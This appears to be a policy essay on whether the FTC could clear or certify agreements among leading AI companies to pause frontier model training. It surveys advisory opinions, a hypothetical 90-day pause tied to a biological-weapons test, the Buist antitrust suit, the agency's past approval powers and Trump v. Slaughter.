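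The FTC does not answer hypothetical questions, so an applicant must have a real plan and must not have started on it. The FTC's *Guidance From the Bureau of Competition*, a 2011 document for would-be applicants, explains that its antitrust staff refuse requests about conduct already under way and may investigate that conduct instead.

The commissioners answer a request themselves, by vote, if it raises a substantial or novel question without clear precedent or if its subject is of significant public interest. The staff handle the rest, and in practice they write most opinions, including many for applicants who wanted an answer from the commissioners. The rules provide for a Commission opinion only "where practicable".

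The FTC will ordinarily refuse to answer a request if an agency is already investigating substantially the same conduct, or if the conduct is the subject of a current proceeding involving the FTC or another government agency. It will also ordinarily refuse if an informed opinion would require "extensive investigation, clinical study, testing, or collateral inquiry". Both grounds appear in the paragraph of the rules on staff advice, but the staff's guidance applies them to Commission opinions as well. The FTC refuses these requests because its staff work from what the applicant sends them, do not routinely verify it, and cannot compel anyone else to supply evidence.

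After the FTC answers an applicant, it puts the request and the opinion on the public record, including names. The applicant can ask the FTC to keep trade secrets out of the record. The staff generally will not let an applicant withdraw a request merely to avoid an unfavorable opinion.

The Commission may later rescind its advice if the public interest requires it. If it does, it promises not to proceed against an applicant for actions taken in good-faith reliance on the advice, provided that the applicant disclosed all the relevant facts fully and accurately and stopped promptly on hearing of the rescission. Most applicants do not get this promise, because it covers only advice from the commissioners and the staff write most of the opinions. The Commission may rescind staff advice and bring a case, and the rules contain no promise about past conduct.

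Even a favorable opinion is normally not a finding that a plan is lawful. When Norman PHO, a network of physicians and a hospital, asked in 2013 about negotiating jointly with insurers, the FTC's staff compared the plan with the case law, considered the efficiencies it might produce, and replied that they had "no present intention" to recommend an enforcement action. The reply described only the staff's intentions at the time, which they could later change.

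### The record since 1982

In December 2024, Parisi, a Brazilian competition lawyer, counted 134 competition opinions on the FTC's website, the oldest from 1982, or about three a year. Of these, 119 concerned health care. Many of the health care applicants wanted to know whether a purchase, often of drugs, fell under a law that lets non-profit institutions buy supplies for their own use at a discount. The other 15 opinions concerned industries ranging from petroleum to online advertising, and the latest of them dates from 2013.

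The FTC's own list is longer, at 387 opinions, because it includes consumer protection. Most of the first entries have nothing to do with competition. They cover topics such as the word "copy" on imitation coins, mercury labels on light bulbs, and whether an undertaker may seat a customer among the caskets before showing a price list. The FTC is used to giving small, precise answers about rules it wrote itself, which is very different from deciding whether the largest AI companies may stop competing for three months.

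FTC staff wrote in 2011 that some opinions had taken only weeks but several months was more typical. The agency can choose to move faster. In March 2020, the FTC and the Justice Department promised to answer requests about joint work on the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

The opinion closest to AI safety work is probably the one the staff gave the Money Services Round Table, a trade association of money transmitters, in September 2013. Its members send money through local agents, such as shops. The association wanted a database of agents whom a member had dropped for breaking the law, the member's policies or the terms of a contract, so that an agent dismissed by one company could not move to the next. Competitors would tell each other whom they had stopped doing business with, which can lead to a boycott.

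The staff applied the rule of reason. They looked at the nature and quantity of the information, why the companies wanted to share it, how they would structure the exchange and who would control it. Three safeguards reassured the staff: a third party would keep the database, no member had to take part, and each member would independently assess the risk and decide whether to hire an agent on the list. The staff concluded that they were unlikely to seek enforcement.

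AI companies could copy most of this for a register of accidents or of dangerous behavior in models. An independent body would hold the reports, the companies would join voluntarily, and each would decide on its own what to do about a warning. They could not copy it for a slowdown agreement, which is meant to stop each company from deciding on its own.

An opinion from January 1995 is a worse sign for a pause agreement. An accreditor of career schools and technical colleges proposed to withdraw accreditation from schools whose tuition was too high. The FTC compared the plan with price-fixing and cited the Professional Engineers case, in which the Supreme Court had rejected public safety as a defense. It rejected the argument that students needed protection because "unfettered competition over tuition levels is unwise or dangerous". It also rejected a milder version in which expensive schools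 would have had to justify their fees to students. The only part it accepted was a plan to collect and pass on tuition figures that were already public. The companies' main argument for a pause looks much like the one the FTC rejected, with the pace of AI development in place of tuition.

### Business review letters

The Justice Department's business review letter works in much the same way, and the department can still sue later. The two agencies decide between themselves which should handle a request, based on jurisdiction and familiarity with the industry, so applicants should not expect an answer from both.

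For a slowdown agreement, a Justice Department business review letter has one advantage, which is that it offers executives reassurance about criminal prosecution that an FTC opinion cannot match. Price-fixing and similar agreements between competitors can be crimes under the Sherman Act, with prison terms of up to ten years, and only the Justice Department can prosecute them. According to its business review regulation, the Department has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared when the applicant made full disclosure.

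### Three companies ask for a 90-day pause

Suppose three AI companies draft an agreement to run the same test of whether a new model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If any company's model reaches a set score, all three will stop training models above a certain size for 90 days while they look for a remedy. The companies ask the FTC for an opinion on the draft.

The companies must ask for an opinion before they sign an agreement. The FTC's staff tolerate some preparation, including discussions with potential customers, but not a joint agreement on competitively significant terms that each company would otherwise decide alone. The speed of training a new model is surely such a term. The companies must also be able to say truthfully that they don't already have such an agreement. If they do, as the consumers who sued them in September allege, the staff must refuse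 the request and may investigate.

The pause might never happen, because it depends on a test that no model has failed yet. The question need not be hypothetical, though, if the companies intend to sign and the draft specifies the test, the score and the models it covers. A clause such as "We may slow down if things look dangerous" would not be specific enough.

The novelty of the question and the public interest in it would both justify an opinion from the commissioners. A pending private lawsuit probably would not prevent one, because no government agency is a party to it. The FTC's consumer-protection inquiry into AI companies presumably would not prevent one either, because it concerns different conduct.

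The rule on extensive testing is a more serious obstacle. To decide whether the pause is justified, the staff would have to judge whether the test measures real danger, whether the score is sensible, and whether 30 days would do as well as 90. They cannot run the models or summon a biologist to contradict the companies. They could avoid these judgments by following the Professional Engineers case and ignoring the safety benefit, but then they would have little reason to approve the pause and would probably say no. The pause might deserve approval if they counted the benefit, but deciding that is too hard for this procedure.

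Market power raises a similar problem. The staff advise applicants that the procedure suits cases where the important market facts are clear and legality is unlikely to depend on market power. Under the rule of reason, the legality of an agreement among three leading AI companies would depend heavily on market power. The staff say that when they cannot carry out a full analysis, they may still tell an applicant whether a plan is illegal per se. An opinion that the pause is not illegal per se, with no view on the rest, may be the best the companies can hope for. It would help them argue that a court should hear their defense of the pause.

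The companies would have to request an opinion before a model fails the test, because an answer that takes several months would otherwise arrive after the 90 days are over. They would be clearing the agreement as a standing arrangement, perhaps a year before anyone needs it. By the time they use it, the models, the test and the market may all have changed, and any material difference between the request and what the companies actually do is likely to make the opinion inoperative.

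### Who could still sue

Now suppose that everything goes well and the commissioners vote for a favorable opinion. The companies sign, a model fails, and the pause begins.

| Possible plaintiff | Does the opinion stop it? | What it could seek |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Only for conduct in good-faith reliance, and only until it rescinds | An order to end the agreement |
| Justice Department | No | An injunction, and criminal penalties if it treats the pause as a per se offense |
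| State attorneys general | No | An injunction and triple damages for residents, as well as claims under state law |
| Customers | No | An injunction, triple damages and legal fees |

The FTC's own promise offers less protection than it appears to. If a new majority rescinded the opinion on day 40, the companies would have to end the joint pause promptly to keep their protection. Any of them could continue to hold back on its own, but none could count on the others to do the same. The rule makes sense for a pricing plan, which a company can drop without endangering anyone. Here, companies would have to abandon a precaution during the emergency it was designed for in order to stay protected.

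State attorneys general can enforce federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. An attorney general who dislikes AI companies or is running for governor may want to sue them.

The customers are the most likely plaintiffs. As a rough illustration, suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for the three companies' products, and a jury finds that the pause made the subscriptions worth 5 percent less for three months. The loss would be $30 million, which the court would triple to $90 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the three companies, and federal antitrust law would give that company no right to recover a share from the others. The amount isn't ruinous for companies this large, but it grows in proportion to the loss the jury accepts, and corporate customers pay far more than $20. Plaintiffs generally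 have four years to sue.

A rival outside the agreement would usually have a weaker case. Antitrust plaintiffs have to show harm from a loss of competition, and a company trying to catch up gains when the leaders stop. The rival's case would be stronger if the agreement also cut it off from something it needed.

The opinion might help the companies in court. The staff think that their opinions may have persuasive value, and a judge might hesitate to condemn outright an agreement that five commissioners had examined. But the request could also help the plaintiffs, who need facts that make an agreement plausible, because the FTC would have published the agreement on its website with the companies' names on it.

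### The lawsuit of September 2026

The consumers filed Buist v. Anthropic, their case over the alleged AI slowdown, in federal court in the Northern District of California on September 18. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. Their only claim is under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

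*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) details the complaint, most of which concerns a single day, September 12. Dario Amodei published his essay that morning. Elon Musk endorsed it within about an hour, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed. The plaintiffs describe this as an offer and three acceptances, all made in public. They add that two days later Altman said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

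The public exchange alone would make a weak case, but the plaintiffs also allege private coordination, which could be more damaging. They cite a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged pressure "not to unilaterally slow" their work. They also allege that a working group has met regularly since then, and they cite OpenAI's confirmation on September 15 that the three companies had been working together for weeks. Regular meetings give competitors an opportunity to agree, but they don't prove that anyone agreed to slow down rather than just share information about safety. The allegations of private coordination don't include SpaceXAI, the fourth defendant. No court has ruled on any of the plaintiffs' allegations.

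Plaintiffs in a price-fixing case normally allege that a price rose. These plaintiffs allege that the price stayed the same while the product improved more slowly than it would have under competition, and they call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They concede that the overcharge has not shown up yet, because the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop. To win damages, they would have to establish how good a model would have been if nobody had held it back, which no one can observe. An injunction might be easier to win because they would need to show only a threat of future harm.

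Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Courts generally protect such requests from antitrust liability. The subscribers' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, opposes "private self-serving agreements" on AI safety, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Public certification would address at least part of that complaint. An advisory opinion would also be public, but the agreement would remain a private one that a federal agency had chosen not to challenge.

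Another consumer case suggests that the companies might get antitrust claims dismissed early. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim in a proposed class action by ChatGPT users against Microsoft but refused to send the users' claims to private arbitration. The case is only a loose guide because it concerned Microsoft's alleged insistence that OpenAI buy computing power only from Microsoft, not an agreement among rivals to hold back.

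As of early October, none of the four defendants in Buist had responded to the complaint, and the court had not certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. By early December there were no reports of a ruling or settlement. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is to hold the first case conference on December 23.

### From an opinion to certification

To turn an advisory opinion into certification, Congress would first have to make it bind people other than the FTC. The statute would need to provide that conduct within the terms of a clearance does not violate federal or state antitrust law, no matter who sues. Without such a clause, even a fully independent certifier with expert staff could not stop a lawsuit like Buist.

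Congress would also have to give the certifier authority to weigh safety against competition, which courts cannot do under the Professional Engineers case, and a standard for doing so. The certifier would need power to demand documents, hire testers and hear from customers and rivals, because an opinion based on the applicants' own account is a poor basis for taking away other people's right to sue. It would also need a short deadline for its decisions.

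Rescission would also need different treatment. Companies should lose a clearance they obtained by lying. But if the certifier merely changes its mind, a statute could protect everything they did before the change and give them time to end the pause safely. The statute could also require the certifier to publish its reasons and let a court review them.

Australia already has most of this. Its Competition and Consumer Commission can authorize an agreement between competitors if it does no real harm to competition or brings a net benefit to the public. Parisi stresses that authorization protects the companies from legal action, which gives them a reason to apply that American companies lack. The Australian agency can demand information from the applicants and from third parties, and it publishes a draft decision for comment. It generally has six months to decide, with a possible extension of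 up to six more. That would be too slow for an emergency, but the agency can also grant interim authorization while it considers a case. In March 2020 it did so within days for supermarkets that wanted to coordinate supplies. The FTC has nothing comparable. It could adopt a shorter timetable or a comment period for advisory opinions on its own, but it cannot take away other people's right to sue.

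### General guidance

General guidance spares each company from having to request its own advisory opinion. The "safety zones" in the Collaboration Guidelines of 2000 are probably the best model for the guidance AI companies could hope to get.

One zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of each market affected. Another covered joint research where at least three other independent efforts had the assets and the incentive to do similar work. In ordinary circumstances the agencies would not challenge an agreement inside a zone. Joint safety research by two small AI companies might well have qualified. An agreement among the three leaders would presumably have exceeded 20 percent, and it might also have failed the research test if too few others could do similar work. The zones also excluded anything illegal per se, so companies planning a pause would have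 had to settle whether it was illegal per se, the hardest question about a pause, before relying on the guidelines.

On December 11, 2024, the FTC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, to withdraw the Collaboration Guidelines. The majority told businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead. Donald Trump had named Ferguson as the next chairman the day before. Ferguson accepted that guidelines of that age might need revising, but he objected to withdrawing them without a replacement just before control of the agency changed hands.

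Ferguson had been chairman for more than a year when he began replacing the old guidelines, with the joint inquiry of February 2026. Some respondents asked for an AI safe harbor, which only Congress can create. But the agencies could write a new safety zone, perhaps for joint testing, incident reports and common standards, which is close to what the Mercatus Center requested. By early December there was no sign of new guidelines.

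A safety zone for slowdown agreements would be a bigger step, and Ferguson is unlikely to take it, given his public suspicion of the AI companies' request for an exemption. If he did, the zone would protect companies from even fewer potential challengers than an advisory opinion nominally does, because nobody would have examined their particular agreement. The promise to spare companies that relied on advice in good faith covers only the party that requested the advice, not companies that merely read the guidelines.

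Guidance can still influence people it doesn't bind. Parisi describes how federal judges in Oregon and New York relied on the 2023 Merger Guidelines when they blocked a merger of supermarket chains and a merger of handbag makers in 2024. The Oregon judge noted that such guidelines do not bind courts but often persuade them. The judges relied on the guidelines partly because the agencies could cite decades of merger decisions in support. No court has yet decided whether AI companies may pause together, so guidelines on that subject would have much less precedent to support them.

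Guidelines would also be easy to reverse. The agencies can withdraw them without asking for public comment and with immediate effect. In 2023 they withdrew their policy statements on health care, which included safety zones for some exchanges of information. The staff's 2011 advice on how to request an opinion still refers applicants to those statements. A change of control does not always bring a reversal. In February 2025 Ferguson kept the Biden administration's Merger Guidelines in force, arguing that businesses and courts need stability, but nothing obliges the next chairman to do the same. An AI company that planned a safety program around favorable guidelines could count on them only until the next change of majority at the FTC or of leadership at the Justice Department, because either agency could withdraw its support alone.

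## How the FTC has used earlier powers to approve industry rules

Besides giving advisory opinions, the FTC has endorsed trade codes, registered export cartels, approved private programs for children's privacy and reviewed the rules of horse racing. Its chairman also has a say in the emergency agreements companies may make under the Defense Production Act. This record is the best test of the claim that the agency has the experience to certify slowdown agreements.

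| Power | What the FTC decides | Deadline | Protection from antitrust suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade practice conferences, from 1919 | Whether an industry's code is lawful | None | None |
| Webb-Pomerene Act, 1918 | Nothing in advance | Exporters register within 30 days of forming an association | An exemption for export trade |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | Whether a private program protects children as well as the FTC's own rule does | 180 days | Not its purpose |
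| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, 2020 | Whether a private body's rules are consistent with the Act | 60 days from publication | Not its purpose |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Nothing; the chairman advises the Attorney General | None | A defense to federal and state claims |

Of these powers, only those under the Webb-Pomerene Act and the Defense Production Act involve an antitrust exemption. Under Webb-Pomerene, the FTC only receives the companies' papers, and under the Defense Production Act, its chairman gives advice. The commissioners have voted on many codes, programs and rules, but none of these powers lets them decide in advance whether competitors may do something that antitrust law would otherwise forbid.

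### Trade codes and the Justice Department

At a trade practice conference, members of an industry met to agree on rules of fair dealing, usually with an FTC commissioner presiding. They voted on each resolution, and the commission then sorted the resulting rules into two groups. It approved the Group I rules, which prohibited conduct it already considered illegal, but merely accepted the Group II rules as expressions of what the trade thought proper.

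Herbert Hoover, Secretary of Commerce for most of the 1920s, wanted the FTC to do much more. He hoped it would approve exchanges of information between competitors in advance (Kirat and Marty 2020). In 1921 he asked the Attorney General to take a position on such exchanges, and was told that the Justice Department did not have to rule on private conduct outside court. The next year Hoover, FTC chairman Nelson Gaskill and a senator tried to draft a bill giving trade associations immunity from antitrust law, but they had failed by the fall. The FTC could therefore offer an industry only its approval, which did not bind the Justice Department or private plaintiffs.

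Even so, the FTC held conferences for 57 industries in the year to June 1930, nearly twice as many as the year before. They included makers of greeting cards, bottle caps and prison equipment. Manufacturers of knit underwear met in late May 1930 and received the commission's answer on July 7. Manufacturers of metal lath, who had met in June 1929, waited almost ten months for theirs.

The danger was that competitors could use a code to keep prices up. Even a rule that sounds fair, such as a ban on selling below cost, can work as a minimum price if the members also agree on what counts as cost. Historians generally credit the Justice Department with ending the boom in codes. Its antitrust lawyers took a harder line after 1929 and objected to some codes on these grounds.

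The commission then reconsidered the codes it had already handled, covering 62 industries in one year, according to the *Annual Report of the Federal Trade Commission* (1931). In the first few months it reviewed 50 of these codes, changing 42 and leaving 8 as they were. It also stopped endorsing a number of rules that it had previously approved or accepted. *Federal Trade Commission Re-Words and Re-Groups Trade Practice Rules of Millwork Industry*, which appeared in a trade journal in September 1931, describes one such case. The millwork industry had adopted 18 resolutions in Chicago in May 1928, and the FTC reworded some of them and divided them between the two groups. The commission still used the procedure, and approved codes for 34 more industries over the same year.

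The commission corrected itself, but only after it had endorsed the codes and, by the usual account, only after the Justice Department pointed out the problem. The department could press its objection because an FTC endorsement exempted no one from antitrust law. If the codes had carried an exemption, the department could have complained but not sued. Certification of slowdown agreements would remove the department's ability to sue unless Congress deliberately kept it.

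Afterwards the commission described its role more modestly. Robert Freer, a commissioner, told manufacturers of toilet goods in 1936 that it could neither approve nor receive rules that condoned illegal conduct, even indirectly. He put the number of trade practice conferences by then at nearly 200 (Freer 1936). *Control of Unfair Competitive Practices Through Trade Practice Conference Procedure* (1941), a study the FTC wrote for the Temporary National Economic Committee, found that about 90 percent of a typical code consisted of Group I rules, which spelled out existing law. The FTC's experience with these later codes is of little use here, because companies don't need an exemption to obey the law but may well need one for a slowdown agreement.

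### Exporters who only have to register

Congress gave exporters the exemption that Hoover could not get for trade associations. The Webb-Pomerene Act lets American competitors form an association to sell their goods abroad. The association must not restrain trade within the United States, restrain a domestic competitor's exports, or deliberately raise or lower American prices. In 1929 such associations exported goods worth $724 million.

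An association registers with the FTC and reports to it every January. The FTC cannot refuse the registration. If it later concludes that an association has broken the law, it may recommend changes. If the association ignores them, the U.S. Code's *Promotion of Export Trade* provisions require the FTC to refer its findings to the Attorney General, who decides what to do. The AI bills of 2026 largely follow this notice model.

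The FTC had more influence when it interpreted the law. At first an association had to act as its members' foreign selling agent to qualify for the exemption. In 1924, replying to questions from silver producers, the agency extended the exemption to associations that only shared out export orders and fixed export prices. *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations (1993)* describes this reply, which became known as the "Silver Letter". If an AI law left the meaning of "slowdown" to its certifier, the certifier could broaden the law in the same way.

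Registered exporters could still be sued. In the 1940s the Justice Department sued associations of alkali producers for dividing world markets with foreign companies. The associations argued that the FTC had to investigate them first. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1945, and a trial court ruled against the associations in 1949.

Exporters never used the law as much as Congress had hoped. Many government and business officials blamed uncertainty about antitrust liability, which the exemption should have removed, according to *Clarifying Webb-Pomerene Act Needed to Help Increase U.S. Exports*, a 1970s report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. In May 2005 the FTC's *Webb-Pomerene Act Filings* listed seven associations, whose products included cotton, soda ash and dried fruit.

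The closest American precedent for certifying an AI agreement is probably the Export Trading Company Act of 1982. It lets exporters apply for a certificate that protects the conduct it describes from criminal antitrust prosecution and triple damages, although people the exporters injure can still sue for their actual losses. The Secretary of Commerce has 90 days to decide and needs the Attorney General's agreement to issue the certificate, but the FTC has no part in the decision.

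### Private programs for children's privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts how websites and apps collect information from children under 13. An industry group can write guidelines and ask the FTC to approve them as a "safe harbor". Companies that join an approved program and follow its guidelines count as complying with the FTC's privacy rule, which is different from being exempt from antitrust law.

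The FTC must take public comment on the guidelines and act on the application within 180 days. The applicant must show that its program protects children at least as well as the rule does. It must also review every member's practices at least once a year and discipline members that fall short (Mintz, *FTC Approves Another COPPA Safe Harbor Program*, 2014).

The kidSAFE Seal Program applied for FTC approval in August 2013. Some commenters doubted that it could make its members comply, so its operator changed the program, and the FTC approved it in February 2014, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014). Public comment is supposed to prompt such changes. Because applicants can fix a weak program while the FTC considers it, the number of refusals would be a poor measure of how strict the agency is.

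The approved programs were harder to supervise. One of the first was TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. In 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that, between 2006 and 2013, it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to carry out across its seal programs. Aristotle International, which the FTC approved in 2012, lost its approval in August 2021 after the agency became concerned that it might not have monitored its members sufficiently. Bloomberg Law's *Aristotle Loses FTC Approval for Children's Privacy Compliance* (2021) reports that it was the first program to lose approval in two decades. The National Law Review's *FTC Takes Aristotle International Off the COPPA Safe Harbor List* (2021) reports that the removal cut the number of programs from seven to six. The TRUSTe case suggests that the FTC wasn't always watching closely, so a single removal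 in twenty years doesn't necessarily mean that the programs were good.

Several people want independent auditors to test AI models under a federal agency's supervision, and the COPPA programs give a fair idea of how that would work. Companies pay the programs that check them, which gives the programs a reason to be lenient. The FTC knows what a privacy program should achieve because it wrote the rule that the program's guidelines have to match, but it has not written a rule on when an AI model is too dangerous to train.

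### Horse racing and the limits of delegation

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 set up national regulation of racetrack safety and doping, and let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write the rules. Congress put the FTC in charge of supervising the Authority, although the agency had no particular knowledge of racehorses. The FTC's *Procedures for Submission of Rules Under the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act* (2021) explained how the Authority should submit proposed rules. After public comment, the FTC must approve any rule "consistent with" the Act and the FTC's procedures.

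This test let the commission approve rules on horse medicine without deciding whether they were good medicine. The FTC's list of its decisions from March 2022 to December 2025 contains 13 approvals of rules or rule changes and one disapproval. It disapproved the anti-doping rule in December 2022 because a federal appeals court had just held the Act unconstitutional, and the commission did not want to approve a national rule that might not apply nationally. It approved an anti-doping rule the following March.

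The National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association, which represents owners and trainers, said that the first approval exposed the "illusion of governmental supervisory control". It complained in US Trotting News' *FTC rubber stamps HISA safety regulations* (2022) that the FTC had accepted every safety rule. The association was suing to overturn the Act, so it had a motive to put the point strongly. But under the original law, a commissioner who thought a rule unwise could do little about it if the rule was consistent with the Act.

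That weakness nearly ended the scheme. In November 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the horsemen. The court reasoned that a private body may help a federal agency make rules, but the agency must have the final say, and the FTC could not rewrite the Authority's rules or reject them on policy grounds. The Supreme Court had raised a similar objection in 1935, when it struck down the New Deal's industrial codes partly because Congress had given away too much of its power to make law. Trade groups had largely written those codes, which did carry an antitrust exemption.

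Congress amended the Act within weeks, giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The FTC (2023) then announced on January 3 that it had ratified its earlier orders. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law that March. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit agreed that the amendment had fixed the problem with rulemaking, but struck down the Authority's enforcement powers because the Authority could investigate and punish people without the FTC's control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider these cases. By then the commission had tightened its supervision through *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority Oversight* (2024), a rule meant to keep the Authority publicly accountable and its finances prudent.

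The litigation matters less for a voluntary agreement, which binds only the companies that sign it. It would matter a great deal if Congress let a body run by AI companies impose a pause on other developers. The FTC would then need the power to overrule that body, and would have to understand the technical dispute to use that power sensibly. In horse racing, it could at least start from standards that racing regulators and veterinarians had developed over decades.

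### The Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already comes close to certification. It lets companies make "voluntary agreements," sponsored by a federal official, that help provide for the national defense. The official needs the Attorney General's approval before discussing an agreement with industry, and the Attorney General must consult the FTC's chairman before giving it. The official must later certify that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must then consult the chairman again and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably serve the purpose. Companies that carry out the agreement have a defense against antitrust claims, including those brought by states and private plaintiffs.

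The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure during the pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August.

An administration that wanted a slowdown agreement could try the same route without new legislation. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which some AI risks threaten. But Congress wrote the law mainly to increase production, so a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to produce less. The FTC would have little influence, because the Attorney General can disregard its chairman's advice. The chairman also gives that advice alone, so the commissioners don't vote or publish dissents.

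### Judging a danger in time

Approving the three companies' 90-day pause over biological weapons would demand more of the FTC than any of its earlier powers did, because the commissioners would have to judge the danger. Under the earlier powers, they only compared a text with a law or one of their own rules, or filed it.

The deadlines also do not suit an emergency. The 180 days allowed for approving a privacy program are twice the length of the pause. The 60 days for a horse racing rule begin when the FTC publishes the rule for comment, and the companies could hardly publish details of how their model helps to make a pathogen.

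The FTC can work faster than that in other fields. Companies that plan a large merger generally have to notify both antitrust agencies and wait 30 days while the staff decide whether to investigate further. The material is confidential, and most of it comes from the companies. Merger review is therefore better preparation for certification than the FTC's work on trade codes or horseracing rules. But the staff review mergers for harm to competition, which the FTC has studied for a century, and AI safety would be newer to them.

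Evidence is also easier to get than it is for advisory opinions. The FTC's founding statute lets it order companies to answer questions and hand over documents, and the agency has used this power on AI companies. Its general studies under this power are slow. It sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report on their data practices in September 2024.

The commission sometimes judges scientific claims, mostly in advertising. Around 1930 it ordered the Raladam company to stop advertising its thyroid tablets as a safe cure for obesity. The Supreme Court overturned the order because the FTC had not proved harm to competition, a requirement that Congress later removed. In a modern case the agency can hire outside experts, and the company hires its own to contradict them. That works reasonably well when the two sides disagree and have years to argue. When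 three companies jointly ask for clearance, they all want the same answer, and the FTC would have to find skeptical experts itself.

The FTC has few people who could fill that role. In 1931 it employed 546 people, including 113 attorneys, 97 accountants and 34 economists. Lawyers and economists still do most of its work. In February 2023 it created an Office of Technology, whose staff help the lawyers with matters such as software, data security and AI. They could probably tell whether a company's account of its own test was coherent. There is no public sign that the office has a team able to run a frontier model and determine whether it would help someone make a weapon. Building such a team would be difficult while the agency is shrinking. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he aimed to cut the staff to about 1,100, from roughly 1,300 the autumn before. Hiring would also be difficult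 because AI companies can pay specialists far more than the government can.

The FTC could borrow the expertise from other agencies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has been the federal government's main group for testing frontier models, and the Energy Department's laboratories have specialists in nuclear and biological weapons. Congress could have the Center and the laboratories, rather than private auditors, judge the danger. But the exemption would then depend on a finding from departments whose heads the President could dismiss at will even before the commissioners lost their removal protection.

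## What Trump v. Slaughter changed in law

FTC commissioners had removal protection from 1914, and from 1935 that protection depended on one Supreme Court decision, Humphrey's Executor v. United States. The Court overruled that decision in June 2026. Anyone who wants the FTC or a new body to certify slowdown agreements now has to work out which of the old protections Congress can still use.

### Humphrey's Executor

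William Humphrey was a former Republican congressman who joined the FTC in 1925 and disliked much of what it did, once calling the agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and asked him to resign. Humphrey refused, and in 1933 Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave none of the causes the statute required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

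Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win. In Myers v. United States (1926), the Court had upheld Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft had written broadly about the President's power over everyone who executes the laws. But in 1935 the Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate, on the same day it struck down the New Deal's industrial codes.

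Justice George Sutherland distinguished the two cases by the work the officials did. As *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) summarizes his reasoning, a postmaster's work was purely executive, but the FTC's was not. When the FTC investigated and reported, it was helping Congress, which Sutherland called quasi-legislative. When it recommended remedies in antitrust suits, it was helping the courts, which he called quasi-judicial. When it charged companies with unfair methods of competition, it did some of both. Since he saw no executive power in any of this, he concluded that Congress could limit the President's reasons for dismissing a commissioner. He also argued, on practical grounds that have held up much better than these categories, that an official who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

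In 1958 the Court applied the decision to a commission that settled war claims, again unanimously. Later rulings undermined it. In 1976 the justices held that suing to enforce the law is a task for the executive branch, and in 1983 that an agency exercises executive power when it uses authority from Congress to regulate private conduct. In Morrison v. Olson (1988) they upheld removal protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, but remarked that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive "at least to some degree". In 2020 they struck down removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

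In his majority opinion in Trump v. Slaughter, Chief Justice John Roberts describes these cases as a long retreat from Humphrey's Executor. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagrees in her dissent, pointing out that Morrison extended protection to an official with obvious executive power, and that Roberts himself suggested in 2020 that Congress could fix the Bureau by giving it several heads. Following that suggestion would have created the kind of agency that is unconstitutional under his 2026 reasoning.

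### The removals and the lawsuit

On February 18, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which required many independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House office that already reviewed the rules of ordinary departments. It also made the legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General binding on everyone in the executive branch. The second provision matters more for certification. A decision on one agreement among three companies isn't a rule, so it would probably not need White House review. But it could easily depend on what Congress meant by "artificial intelligence security risk", and under the order the commissioners could not adopt a meaning that the Attorney General had rejected.

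The FTC then had two Republicans and two Democrats, because Lina Khan had resigned after Trump replaced her as chair. In March he dismissed both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. In his letters to them, he cited his authority under Article II of the Constitution and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He gave none of the causes for removal in the statute. Both sued. Bedoya later formally resigned, which ended his claims, and left the case to look for other work, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

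Slaughter won in the lower courts, which had to follow Humphrey's Executor until the Supreme Court overruled it. On July 17, 2025, Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington declared her dismissal unlawful and barred officials from interfering with her work. On September 2 a divided appeals court refused to suspend that order. The panel thought the government had "no likelihood of success", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In May the Supreme Court had let Trump keep a member of the National Labor Relations Board out of office, but the panel reasoned that Humphrey's Executor, which was about the FTC, still governed that agency.

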